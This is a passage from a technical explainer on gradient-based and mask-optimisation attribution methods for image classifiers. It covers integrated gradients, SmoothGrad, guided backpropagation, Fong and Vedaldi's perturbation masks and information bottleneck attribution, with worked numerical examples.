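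Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has no content and gives a network output near zero. An adversarial example (an image altered slightly to fool the network) can also give a near-zero output, but its content would leave traces in the heatmap. They use a black image and mention noise as an alternative. A black baseline brings back the black-ball problem, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel. Averaging over baselines drawn from a dataset is another option, but it requires other images.

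In practice, a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral and requires $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes. With five points, the one-input example has slopes 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 0.8 instead of 1. With 21 points it gives 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so a large gap means there were too few steps.

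Attributions can add up to the correct total without dividing it sensibly among the pixels. On the three-pixel network, the straight line from a black image brightens all three pixels together, and no hidden unit switches on or off along the way. Integrated gradients therefore give (6, −3, 0) again. This credits pixel 1 with twice the entire score, although removing pixel 1 alone lowers the score by only 3. The method describes the effect of pixels changing together along one path, which can differ from the effect of deleting any one of them.

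Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to choose integrated gradients because they could not find an experiment that showed whether a fault lay in the heatmap, the network or an unnatural test image. They argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Their broader uniqueness claims did not hold up. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples and supplies new sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

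Even with axioms, the choice of attribution method is partly a matter of taste. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients credit $x_1$ with the whole output of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can change one at a time, gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

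More persuasive evidence comes from a case where integrated gradients exposed a fault in a network. On a model that predicts the activity of molecules, the method gave identical values to atoms bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this pattern to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deal with saturation using less computation. In effect, they replace the slope at each unit with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, both measured from a baseline. In the saturated example, the output changes by 1 while the input changes by 2, so the ratio is 0.5 and the input again gets full credit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017)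 proves that one version of each method is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with a modified gradient function, so it needs only one backward pass.

The saving has a price, because finite ratios do not obey the chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that have the same output for every input:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

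At (3, 1), $f$ and $g$ both output 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ but (2, −1) for $g$. This difference is a fault mainly when the heatmap is meant to explain predictions, since the two networks' predictions are identical.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

Raw saliency maps have bright pixels scattered over regions that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues propose that this speckle comes from meaningless fluctuations in the gradient under tiny changes to the image, though it may instead mark scattered pixels that matter to the network. They gradually changed a photograph into a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01, which a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed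 considerably.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each copy needs a forward and a backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as the raw gradient. Integrated gradients can be smoothed in the same way, but 50 copies with 50 steps each take 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes.

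With enough copies, the average approaches the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the score averaged over noisy versions of the original image. This smoothed score differs from the function that produced the prediction, by an amount that depends on $\sigma$. In the saturated example at $x = 2$, the slope is 1 only for copies that fall below 1. About 2% of them do with $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 16% with $\sigma = 1$, so the averaged slope is 0.02 or 0.16. SmoothGrad can therefore pick up a saturated feature if the noise reaches far enough, but the method includes no rule for choosing $\sigma$.

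Taking absolute values before averaging, rather than after, can also change the heatmap. If a pixel's slope is 5 in half the noisy copies and −5 in the other half, the average slope is 0, but the average absolute value is 5. A variant called VarGrad uses the variance of the slopes instead of their mean. It gives this pixel a score of 25 and a pixel with a constant slope of 5 a score of 0, while the mean ranks the two in the opposite order.

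Noise also pushes some pixels out of the valid range. A fully white pixel becomes brighter than white in half the copies, and such values never appeared in the network's training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range samples as a source of noise that SmoothGrad introduces, and reports that their proportion can reach 12.6%. It adapts the sampling to address this.

The case for SmoothGrad is largely visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the raw gradient or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. This is evidence that the maps look plausible, but if a network really does respond to scattered pixels, smoothing would hide that and make the map look better. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation for the speckle is a conjecture and that the sharpening could have other causes.

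They also found that training a network on noisy images makes its gradients less speckled, and that adding SmoothGrad reduces the speckle further. This is useful to someone about to train a classifier, but it can't repair the maps of a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different model from the one being explained.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that reduce noise by adding noise from those that change backpropagation. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are in the second group, and both take a single backward pass.

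DeconvNet comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which used it to show what input pattern had triggered a chosen unit in a network. At each layer, it sends the unit's activity back towards the pixels by undoing the pooling, setting negative values to zero and applying the filters in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that these steps match an ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, a variant that works on more kinds of network, including their own, which had no max-pooling.

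Let $X$ be the input to a ReLU during the forward pass, $G$ the signal that arrives from the layer above during the backward pass, and $G'$ the signal that the ReLU passes down. The three rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Gradient:}\quad & G' = G\,\mathbf{1}(X > 0)\\
\text{DeconvNet:}\quad & G' = G\,\mathbf{1}(G > 0)\\
\text{Guided backpropagation:}\quad & G' = G\,\mathbf{1}(X > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(G > 0)
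\end{aligned}$$

The gradient blocks the signal at units that were off. DeconvNet blocks negative signals, whether or not the unit was on. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals and any signal at a unit that was off.

In the three-pixel network, the signals arriving at the hidden units are 3 and 4, and only the first unit is on. DeconvNet lets both signals through because they are positive. Pixel 1 gets $2 \times 3 = 6$, pixel 2 gets $-1 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 1$, and pixel 3 gets $1 \times 4 = 4$. Pixel 3 is highlighted even though the only unit it feeds is off, so a small change to the pixel cannot affect the score.

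Guided backpropagation avoids that mistake but can lose evidence against the class. Suppose the score is $3h_1 - 4h_2$ instead and pixel 3 equals 3, which switches the second unit on:

| Network and image | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S = 3h_1 + 4h_2$ at (1, 1, 1) | (6, −3, 0) | (6, 1, 4) | (6, −3, 0) |
| $S = 3h_1 - 4h_2$ at (1, 1, 3) | (6, −7, −4) | (6, −3, 0) | (6, −3, 0) |

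In the second row pixel 3 lowers the score, yet both modified rules give it zero.

Neither method repairs saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues list both among the methods that can give zero to an input that changed the output. On the one-input network, the modified rules do worse than the gradient. At $x = 0.5$ the output is still rising and the gradient is correctly 1, but the signal passed back to the ReLU is −1. Both rules discard that signal, so they give the input zero.

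These methods are attractive because their pictures are crisp. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the crispness in a way that counts against the methods. They analyse a network made of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, with random weights that contain no information about any class. They prove that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation still returns approximately the input image, whichever class one picks.

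The reason is geometric. A filter is on for a patch of the image if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch. Take a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), and four filters: (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Only the first two are on. If the signals from the layer above are both 1, the gradient is the sum of these two filters, (4, 0), which is a scaled copy of the patch. If the signals are 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and is left with (2, 1), which still points roughly in the direction of the patch. Over many filters, the perpendicular parts cancel and the patch remains, and overlapping patches rebuild the image. The true gradient keeps signals of both signs, so for random weights it amounts to noise.

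This effect depends on small filters, because the cancellation takes fewer filters when each one has fewer weights. Nie and colleagues estimate that around a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. In a network where each hidden unit is connected to the whole image, 70,000 units gave a worse reconstruction than 64 small filters did. DeconvNet doesn't check which units were on, so it also returns noise in the simplest network. Max-pooling adds this check, since the largest value in a window usually belongs to a unit that was on, and DeconvNet then starts to reconstruct the image as well.

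The theorem assumes random weights, so it does not directly apply to trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that in a trained network the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and that the modified rules reconstruct the rest. Their experiments on VGG-16, a convolutional network, support this. They altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classed it as "busby", a type of fur hat. The saliency map changed a lot, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 images, switching between two randomly chosen classes also changed the saliency map far more than the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation pictures.

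These results are stronger evidence against the modified rules than for the gradient. A noisy map changes a lot whenever anything changes, and saliency maps also differed widely between classes in an untrained VGG-16, where they could not contain any class information. Rebuffi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that gradient maps, too, tend to be insensitive to the class. Guided backpropagation, though, would produce a crisp outline of the object even if the network had used something else.

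### What softmax ignores

As the previous section described, Srinivas and Fleuret object that adding the same function to every class score changes the saliency map but not the predictions. This proves that predictions do not determine the map, so testing predictions alone cannot show which map is right. It does not prove that ordinary trained networks contain an arbitrary shared function, or that their maps are meaningless. The worry is still reasonable, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not directly constrain whatever the scores have in common.

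SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do not help when applied to scores. Adding $10x_3$ to every score adds 10 to pixel 3's averaged slope in SmoothGrad and $10x_3$ to its integrated gradient from a black baseline. It does help to take the gradient of the difference between two class scores, in which the shared function cancels, or the gradient of the probability or its logarithm. Both changes are simple and add almost no computation. Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients for an output between 0 and 1, so their version avoids this problem.

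A weaker version of the argument, in which the predictions change slightly instead of staying identical, still applies to probability gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the class. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001. This changes the probability by at most about 0.1% of its value, which is too little to notice, but the slope can change by as much as 10.

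Averaging does help against a ripple. SmoothGrad with noise much wider than the ripple cancels it almost entirely. Integrated gradients, if computed exactly, change by no more than 0.002, because they depend on the ripple's height, not its steepness. The softmax shift and the ripple need different repairs, and smoothing the gradient of a probability fixes both. But the gradient still shrinks when a prediction is confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that noise left over from training can then obscure it.

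If score gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens when the density over images implicit in a class score is a good model of real images of that class. To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One was standard, two had training penalties that should improve the implicit model, and one had a penalty that should worsen it. They replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured the networks' accuracy. The two improved networks kept the most accuracy, and the worsened one kept the least.

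A second experiment used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to remove for the standard network. The maps from the two improved networks worked better than the standard network's own map. The networks may rely on similar pixels, and the improved gradients may simply be less noisy. Alternatively, any map that marks the object may do well on this test. Either way, a network's raw score gradient is not the best available account of that network.

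The penalties that improved the gradients reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6% in one case and to 72.2% in the other. Like training on noisy images, they help only someone who can retrain the model.

### Gradient maps for vision transformers

The methods so far were developed for convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and mixes information between tokens through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. A backward pass still produces a map, but the map often shows a grid that follows the patch boundaries.

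Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, split the gradient of such a network into two parts. They write each layer as a matrix-like operation $L(X)$ that depends on the input and then acts on it, plus a constant. By the product rule, the layer's derivative is

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)\big)X$$

The first term describes what the layer does to this input, and the second describes how that operation would change if the input changed. For example, suppose $x$ is a single number and $F(x) = a(x)\,x$, with $a(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The operation is always within 1% of multiplying by 1, but its derivative contributes up to $10x$ to the slope, which near $x = 1$ can be about ten times the first term. Wróbel and colleagues argue that terms like this make transformer gradients unstable, and they discard them.

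The grid remains because it comes from how the network divides up the image. To remove it, they repeat the calculation on slightly rotated or shifted copies of the image, undo each movement in the resulting map, and average the maps. Undoing the movements realigns the object's pixels but not the grid, so averaging blurs the grid away. They also average over random noise, as in SmoothGrad, and finally multiply by the input. The amount of computation grows with the number of copies, as in SmoothGrad.

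The resulting maps are finer and more stable than those of several rival methods, and the highlighted features stayed in place after a 5-degree rotation and a small shift. But a stable map isn't necessarily faithful to the network. The discarded second term reflects how a small change to one patch would redirect attention to another, which is part of how the network reached its decision. For ReLU layers the split makes no difference, because the on-or-off switch has zero slope almost everywhere. For attention it changes the backward rule, so the method needs the same check that guided backpropagation failed. The last step also makes the method miss pixels with the value zero again.

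Vision transformers also differ from one another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods, including the raw gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, on one convolutional network and seven transformer variants. Rankings from the convolutional network did not reliably hold for the transformers. Gradient maps got worse on Swin, which restricts attention to local windows and can leave marks along the window edges. The benchmark had only one convolutional network, so its evidence for comparing the two families is limited, and one of its fidelity measures barely separated the methods. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a repair tested on one architecture will work on another.

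## Optimising a mask for each image

Fong and Vedaldi search directly for the part of the picture whose removal changes the output, rather than correcting the gradient. For each image, they use gradient descent to find a mask that removes a small area and sharply lowers the class probability. This takes hundreds of passes through the target model, but the result is easy to state and check because blurring the masked region stops the network from recognising the object. The main difficulty is that a mask can also lower the probability by introducing artefacts that disrupt the network's output, without hiding the object.

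### Three ways to remove a pixel

With $m(u)$ for the mask value at pixel $u$ (1 keeps the pixel, 0 removes it), the three edits that Fong and Vedaldi consider are

$$\Phi(x;m)(u) = \begin{cases} m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu_0 & \text{constant}\\ m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\eta(u) & \text{noise}\\ \sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(v-u)\,x(v), \quad \sigma(u) = \sigma_0\,(1-m(u)) & \text{blur}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is an average colour, $\eta(u)$ is random noise drawn separately for each pixel, and $g_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped set of weights of width $\sigma$ that add up to one. The first two edits mix each pixel with its replacement. The third blurs it more strongly as the mask value falls, up to a width $\sigma_0$ of 10 pixels. A mask value of 0.5 therefore gives a blur of width 5 rather than an even mix of the original and a fully blurred copy.

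Fong and Vedaldi's printed formula uses $\sigma_0\,m(u)$ as the width, which would blur the pixels the mask is meant to keep. The version above follows Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*.

Fong and Vedaldi wanted edits that resemble plausible photographs, and they used blur by default. Blurring destroys fine detail but keeps the average colour of an area, so a network that recognises a class by a broad patch of colour might still recognise it, and the mask would miss that patch. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a plain grey image instead. They found that networks usually make more certain predictions for a blurred copy than for plain grey, which suggests the blurred copy still carries information.

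### Deletion and preservation

With $f_c$ for the class probability, the deletion and preservation games introduced earlier become two objectives:

$$\text{Deletion: } \min_m\ \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big) \qquad \text{Preservation: } \min_m\ \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

The terms with $\lambda$ add up how much the mask removes or keeps, and the sparsity weight $\lambda$ sets the price.

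The three-pixel network used earlier to explain class saliency maps is small enough that both games can be solved exactly. Its score is $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 3)$. For an image whose pixels are all 1, the score is 3, and setting removed pixels to zero makes the edited image equal to the mask $m$. The second unit then stays off, because $m_2 + m_3$ never exceeds 2, and the score is $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2m_1 - m_2)$. This score replaces the probability in both objectives.

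In the deletion game, removing pixel 3 adds to the penalty without lowering the score, and removing pixel 2 raises the score, so both stay. For pixel 1 the objective is $\lambda(1-m_1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2m_1 - 1)$. While $m_1$ is above 0.5, lowering it by a small amount reduces the score by six times that amount and increases the penalty by $\lambda$ times that amount, so the objective falls if $\lambda$ is below 6. At 0.5 the score reaches zero, and lowering $m_1$ further would only increase the penalty.

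In the preservation game, keeping pixel 2 or pixel 3 makes the objective worse. For pixel 1, the objective is $(\lambda - 6)\,m_1$, so keeping it entirely is best if $\lambda$ is below 6.

| Game | Sparsity weight | Best mask | Score of the edited image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | below 6 | (0.5, 1, 1) | 0 |
| Deletion | above 6 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Preservation | below 6 | (1, 0, 0) | 6 |
| Preservation | above 6 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

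The class saliency map for this image was (6, 3, 0), which made pixel 2 look half as important as pixel 1. Neither mask marks pixel 2 as evidence for the class. Because pixel 2 lowers the class score, the deletion mask leaves it unchanged and the preservation mask removes it. But someone who saw only the preservation mask could not tell pixel 2, whose removal doubles the score, from pixel 3, which has no effect.

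The edited image in the preservation game scores 6, twice the original's score. The objective rewards an image that resembles the class more strongly than the original did, so the mask does not exactly explain the original score. In the deletion mask, the value 0.5 means that fading pixel 1 halfway is enough, not that the pixel is half as important as it could be. Because Fong and Vedaldi minimise a probability, a deletion mask for a real classifier can also succeed by raising another class's score.

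### Many gradients instead of one

Each step of the search runs the network forward on the edited image, runs it backward to find how the probability depends on the mask, and adjusts the mask slightly. In the deletion game on the three-pixel network with $\lambda = 1$, suppose the mask starts as all ones. The slopes of the score with respect to the mask are (6, −3, 0), the same as gradient times input, and the penalty adds −1 to each, giving (5, −4, −1). A step of size 0.05 in the opposite direction lowers $m_1$ from 1 to 0.75. The other two values stay at 1 because the step would raise them above their maximum. A second step lowers $m_1$ to 0.5, where the hidden unit switches off. Only the penalty's slope remains, and it pushes $m_1$ back up, so with shrinking steps the search settles at 0.5.

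The search recomputes the gradient at each edited image, so it stops when the score has fallen by 3 and can fall no further, whereas the single gradient at the original image predicted a fall of 6.

The result also depends on the starting mask. If the preservation game starts from a mask of zeros, both hidden units are off and the score has no slope, so the penalty holds the mask at zero and the search never reaches (1, 0, 0). Fong and Vedaldi start from the smallest centred circle whose blurring removes 99% of the probability that blurring the whole picture would remove.

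The method runs 300 steps for each image, each with one forward and one backward pass. It optimises a mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarges it eightfold to cover an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the search has 784 unknowns instead of 50,176. Using fewer unknowns is meant to prevent the search from finding the wrong kind of mask. It saves little computation, because every step still runs the whole network.

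### Masks that fool the network

Fong and Vedaldi ran the search on a photograph of a maypole that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, had classified correctly with high confidence. When they used a constant colour as the replacement, the mask added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky and left the pole intact, and the network no longer classified the picture correctly. On a photograph of a cup, they combined all three edits and tried to suppress the five most probable classes together, and the mask added intricate swirls along the rim.

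Both masks meet the objective because they lower the probability. They also show that odd patterns can disrupt the network, but they don't show what it relies on in ordinary photographs. The problem arises because the mask is optimised by following the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, which is also how people make adversarial examples. A mask with a free value at every pixel can easily form one. Fong and Vedaldi found that the constant and noise edits were more prone to this than blur, since they can create sharp contrasts more easily.

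Wagner and colleagues measured how far the problem can go, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each one, they chose an absent class, the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. They then started from a plain grey image and searched for the parts of the photograph that, when uncovered, made that class most probable. The search succeeded for every photograph on all four networks they tried. For one picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, it produced an "explanation" that the network classified as "limousine" with a probability of 1. This was close to a worst case, because the masks had separate values for red, green and blue and there was no penalty on their size. Still, it shows that a high class probability in the edited image is not enough to make a mask credible.

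### Defences and what they cost

Fong and Vedaldi add two terms to the deletion game to discourage such masks:

$$\min_m\ \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);m)\big)\Big]$$

The middle term is a total-variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values. With $\beta = 3$, a jump from 0 to 1 in one step adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change in four steps of 0.25 adds only $4 \times 0.25^3 = 0.0625$. The search therefore tends towards soft edges. The last term uses jitter, which shifts the image by a few pixels at random relative to the mask, so that a pattern that works only in one exact position fails on average. Enlarging a coarse mask and blurring the result is a third defence against such patterns.

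All of these defences reduce detail. Each value in a 28-by-28 mask covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the mask can't trace something as thin as a wire or a whisker. Jitter makes boundaries unreliable at scales smaller than the shift. Fong and Vedaldi also found that heatmaps were poor for very small objects, which they attributed to the penalties for size and roughness. Wagner and colleagues add that the strength of these defences has to be set by hand.

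Smooth masks also keep irrelevant parts of the image. If a relevant pattern lies on top of an irrelevant one, a smooth mask must keep both or remove both. Masks without smoothing, however, can create edges that were not in the original image. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measured this with a "hallucination score", the number of edges that appear only in the masked image divided by the number of edges in the original. Across 500 ImageNet photographs, smooth masks scored almost zero, while unsmoothed masks scored extremely high. For a photograph of a barn, the unsmoothed mask produced an artificial barn.

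Their alternative, ShearletX, represents the image as a sum of small, oriented, edge-like components called shearlets. It masks these instead of pixels, searching for the few that keep the class probable. Kolek and colleagues prove that, for an idealised continuous image, weakening these components cannot create new edges. In a picture of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child, which a smooth mask could not do. The method took about five times as long as smooth pixel masks. Its output is also an edited picture rather than a ranking of pixels, and it may show the wrong colours where colour does not affect the network's prediction.

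Wagner and colleagues avoid both smoothing and coarse masks by filtering the gradients. Their rule is that no unit may respond more strongly to the edited image than it did to the original. In a ReLU network, with $h_i(x)$ for the response of unit $i$, this means

$$0 \le h_i(\Phi(x;m)) \le h_i(x)$$

They enforce the rule in the backward pass by blocking the gradient at any unit that has exceeded its limit. When they repeated the test with absent classes, the search succeeded for 0.2% of the photographs on one network and none on the other three.

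The rule changes the result of the preservation game on the three-pixel network. Without it, the best mask was (1, 0, 0), which makes the first hidden unit respond with 2, although its response to the original image was 1. With the rule, the best mask is (0.5, 0, 0) and the score is 3, the same as for the original image. The result no longer exaggerates the class, but it also no longer shows that pixel 2 was lowering the score, so the rule can suppress a real effect as well as artificial ones. The rule also requires access to every layer of the target model, and it doesn't remove all traces of the architecture. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the masks showed a grid pattern that was faintly visible even outside the object.

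The extra detail is useful where colour or fine texture matters. Using a separate mask for each colour channel, Wagner and colleagues found that explanations of "school bus" kept the yellow, while those of "minivan" kept mostly edges. They tested this by swapping the colour channels of the photographs, after which 8.3% of the school buses kept their correct label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. The samples were small (42 school buses and 21 minivans), but the difference is large, and the test did not use the masks.

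### Checks on the masks

Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to edited images, so further edits can test it. In their largest test, they blurred the learned masks further and thresholded them at various levels, leaving simple shapes in which every pixel was either kept or removed. They applied these shapes to 5,000 ImageNet photographs using the constant, noise and blur edits, and the class probability fell quickly under all three. This is good evidence that the masks did not depend on subtle patterns, which the blurring and thresholding would have destroyed. It is weaker evidence that they marked the right parts of the object, because any mask covering the whole object would probably pass.

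In a second check, Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around the highlighted region, blurred everything inside it, and looked for the smallest box that removed a given share of the probability. Their masks gave smaller boxes on average than the rival heatmaps for reductions of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%.

They had also noticed that the masks seemed to favour animals' faces over their feet. To test this, they took 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes in which people had marked the visible eyes and feet, and averaged the mask in a 5-by-5-pixel window around each mark. In all 76 classes, the mask removed more at the eyes than at the feet. The difference varied widely, with the average mask value at the feet 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers but only 1.07 times for bison. The result describes where the masks removed detail, and it would have been stronger if the researchers had also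 blurred the eyes and feet separately and compared the effects.

Fong and Vedaldi did run that kind of test on a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce". The mask highlighted a spoon, although the picture also contained a jar full of sauce. Blurring a box around the spoon lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar. They then looked through some ImageNet pictures with this label and found that spoons seemed more common than jars. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, cite the case as an example of dataset bias, alongside the classifier that recognised wolves by snow.

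The spoon is only one example, but it shows how best to use a mask. The mask led to an unexpected hypothesis, and a separate edit supported it. A similar edit gave evidence against a rival heatmap that had highlighted a truck's rear bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850.

Sensitivity to artefacts can also help detect adversarial images. Fong and Vedaldi computed masks for ordinary photographs and their adversarial versions, which produced visibly abnormal masks. A classifier trained on 4,000 of these masks told the two kinds apart with 93.6% accuracy on another 1,000. Applying the mask to an adversarial image restored the network's original label in about 41% of 5,000 cases.

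### Extremal perturbations

The sparsity weight is still a problem even when the mask contains no artefacts. In the three-pixel network, changing $\lambda$ from just below 6 to just above it turns a useful mask into an empty explanation. With a real network, the roughness penalty also has a weight. Fong and colleagues point out that probability, area and smoothness have no common unit, so there is no clear way to compare masks made with different weights.

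They fix the area instead. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the image's $N$ pixels, they look for the smooth mask of that size that gives the highest class score:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m}\ S_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert m\rVert_1 = aN$$

They then find the smallest area whose mask scores at least a set level, usually the score of the unedited image, and call that mask an extremal perturbation. In the three-pixel network, if each pixel is either kept or removed entirely, the best mask of size one is (1, 0, 0). It scores 6, more than the original 3, so the smallest sufficient area is one third of the image.

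To enforce the area during gradient descent, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values and compare them with a row of zeros followed by ones, where the target area sets the number of ones. For a target area of one half, the mask values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 become (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9), which the method compares with (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum of squared differences is 0.22. A large weight on this sum pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the two lowest towards 0. This weight needs much less tuning than $\lambda$ in the earlier method, because it only has to be large enough to keep the area at its target.

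Smoothness also needs a different treatment, because ordinary blurring would prevent a small mask from reaching 1. Blurring a single 1 among zeros with the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 leaves a peak of 0.5. Fong and colleagues instead place a smooth bump around each mask value and take the highest bump at each pixel rather than the average. With the bump (0.5, 1, 0.5), the same example becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5), which is smooth and fully preserves the central pixel. In practice they use a softened maximum, which is easier to optimise.

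The series of masks shows how the score changes as more of the image is kept. For one porcupine image, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the kept area grew towards the extremal area.

Fong and colleagues argue that an extremal mask describes a whole family of edits, because no smaller mask reaches the same score. This holds for an extremal mask as defined, but the algorithm only approximates one. Gradient descent may miss a better mask, the method considers only smooth masks, and the experiments used only six areas between 5% and 80%. Each area also needs 1,600 steps, so six areas take 9,600 forward and 9,600 backward passes, 32 times as many as the 2017 method.

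### Searching inside the network

Optimising something inside the network can also limit artefacts, because it leaves less freedom to draw new patterns on the image. *Look and Think Twice*, by Cao, Liu and colleagues, introduced feedback networks in 2015, before the image masks described above. According to Fong and Vedaldi, a feedback network learns a gate after every ReLU, and the gates are optimised to raise the class score.

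Suppose the three-pixel network computes $3h_1 - 4h_2$ and both units respond with 1. With gates $z_1$ and $z_2$, the score is $3z_1 - 4z_2$. The search opens the first gate and closes the second, which raises the score from −1 to 3. A backward pass through the gated network then gives pixel slopes of (6, −3, 0). Guided backpropagation gave the same slopes in the previous section by applying a fixed rule about signs, whereas the search closed the second gate because that raised the class score. Both methods remove pixel 3's evidence against the class. Fong and Vedaldi object that the gates are not an edit of the picture, so people can't see from them what the network lost. The method also requires changes to the network's architecture.

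Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add noise to one intermediate layer and measure how much information gets through. They call the method information bottleneck attribution. Let $R$ be the response of one unit in that layer, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be its usual mean and standard deviation, which have to come from other images. The method replaces the response with

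$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a mask value, not a sparsity weight. At 1 the response passes unchanged, and at 0 noise replaces it entirely. Noise with the response's usual mean and spread may disturb later layers less than zeros would.

The search minimises the classification loss plus a weight $\beta$ times an estimate of the information transmitted. For one unit, with $r = (R-\mu)/\sigma$, the estimate works out as

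$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1\big]$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts this to bits. With $\lambda = 0$ the result is 0 bits. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a unit at its usual mean transmits about 0.46 bits, and one two standard deviations from its mean transmits about 1.18 bits. An unusual response therefore counts as more informative at the same noise level. The method sums the bits over all channels at each position to produce a heatmap, then enlarges it to the size of the image.

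Schulz and colleagues use 10 steps with 10 noisy copies each, so a heatmap takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Without blurring, the masks again formed a grid, because pooling and convolutions that skip positions leave parts of their input unused. The researchers blur the mask during the search to prevent this. The blurring removes some detail, and the enlargement removes more. In an example with monkeys and a tree, the monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree almost none.

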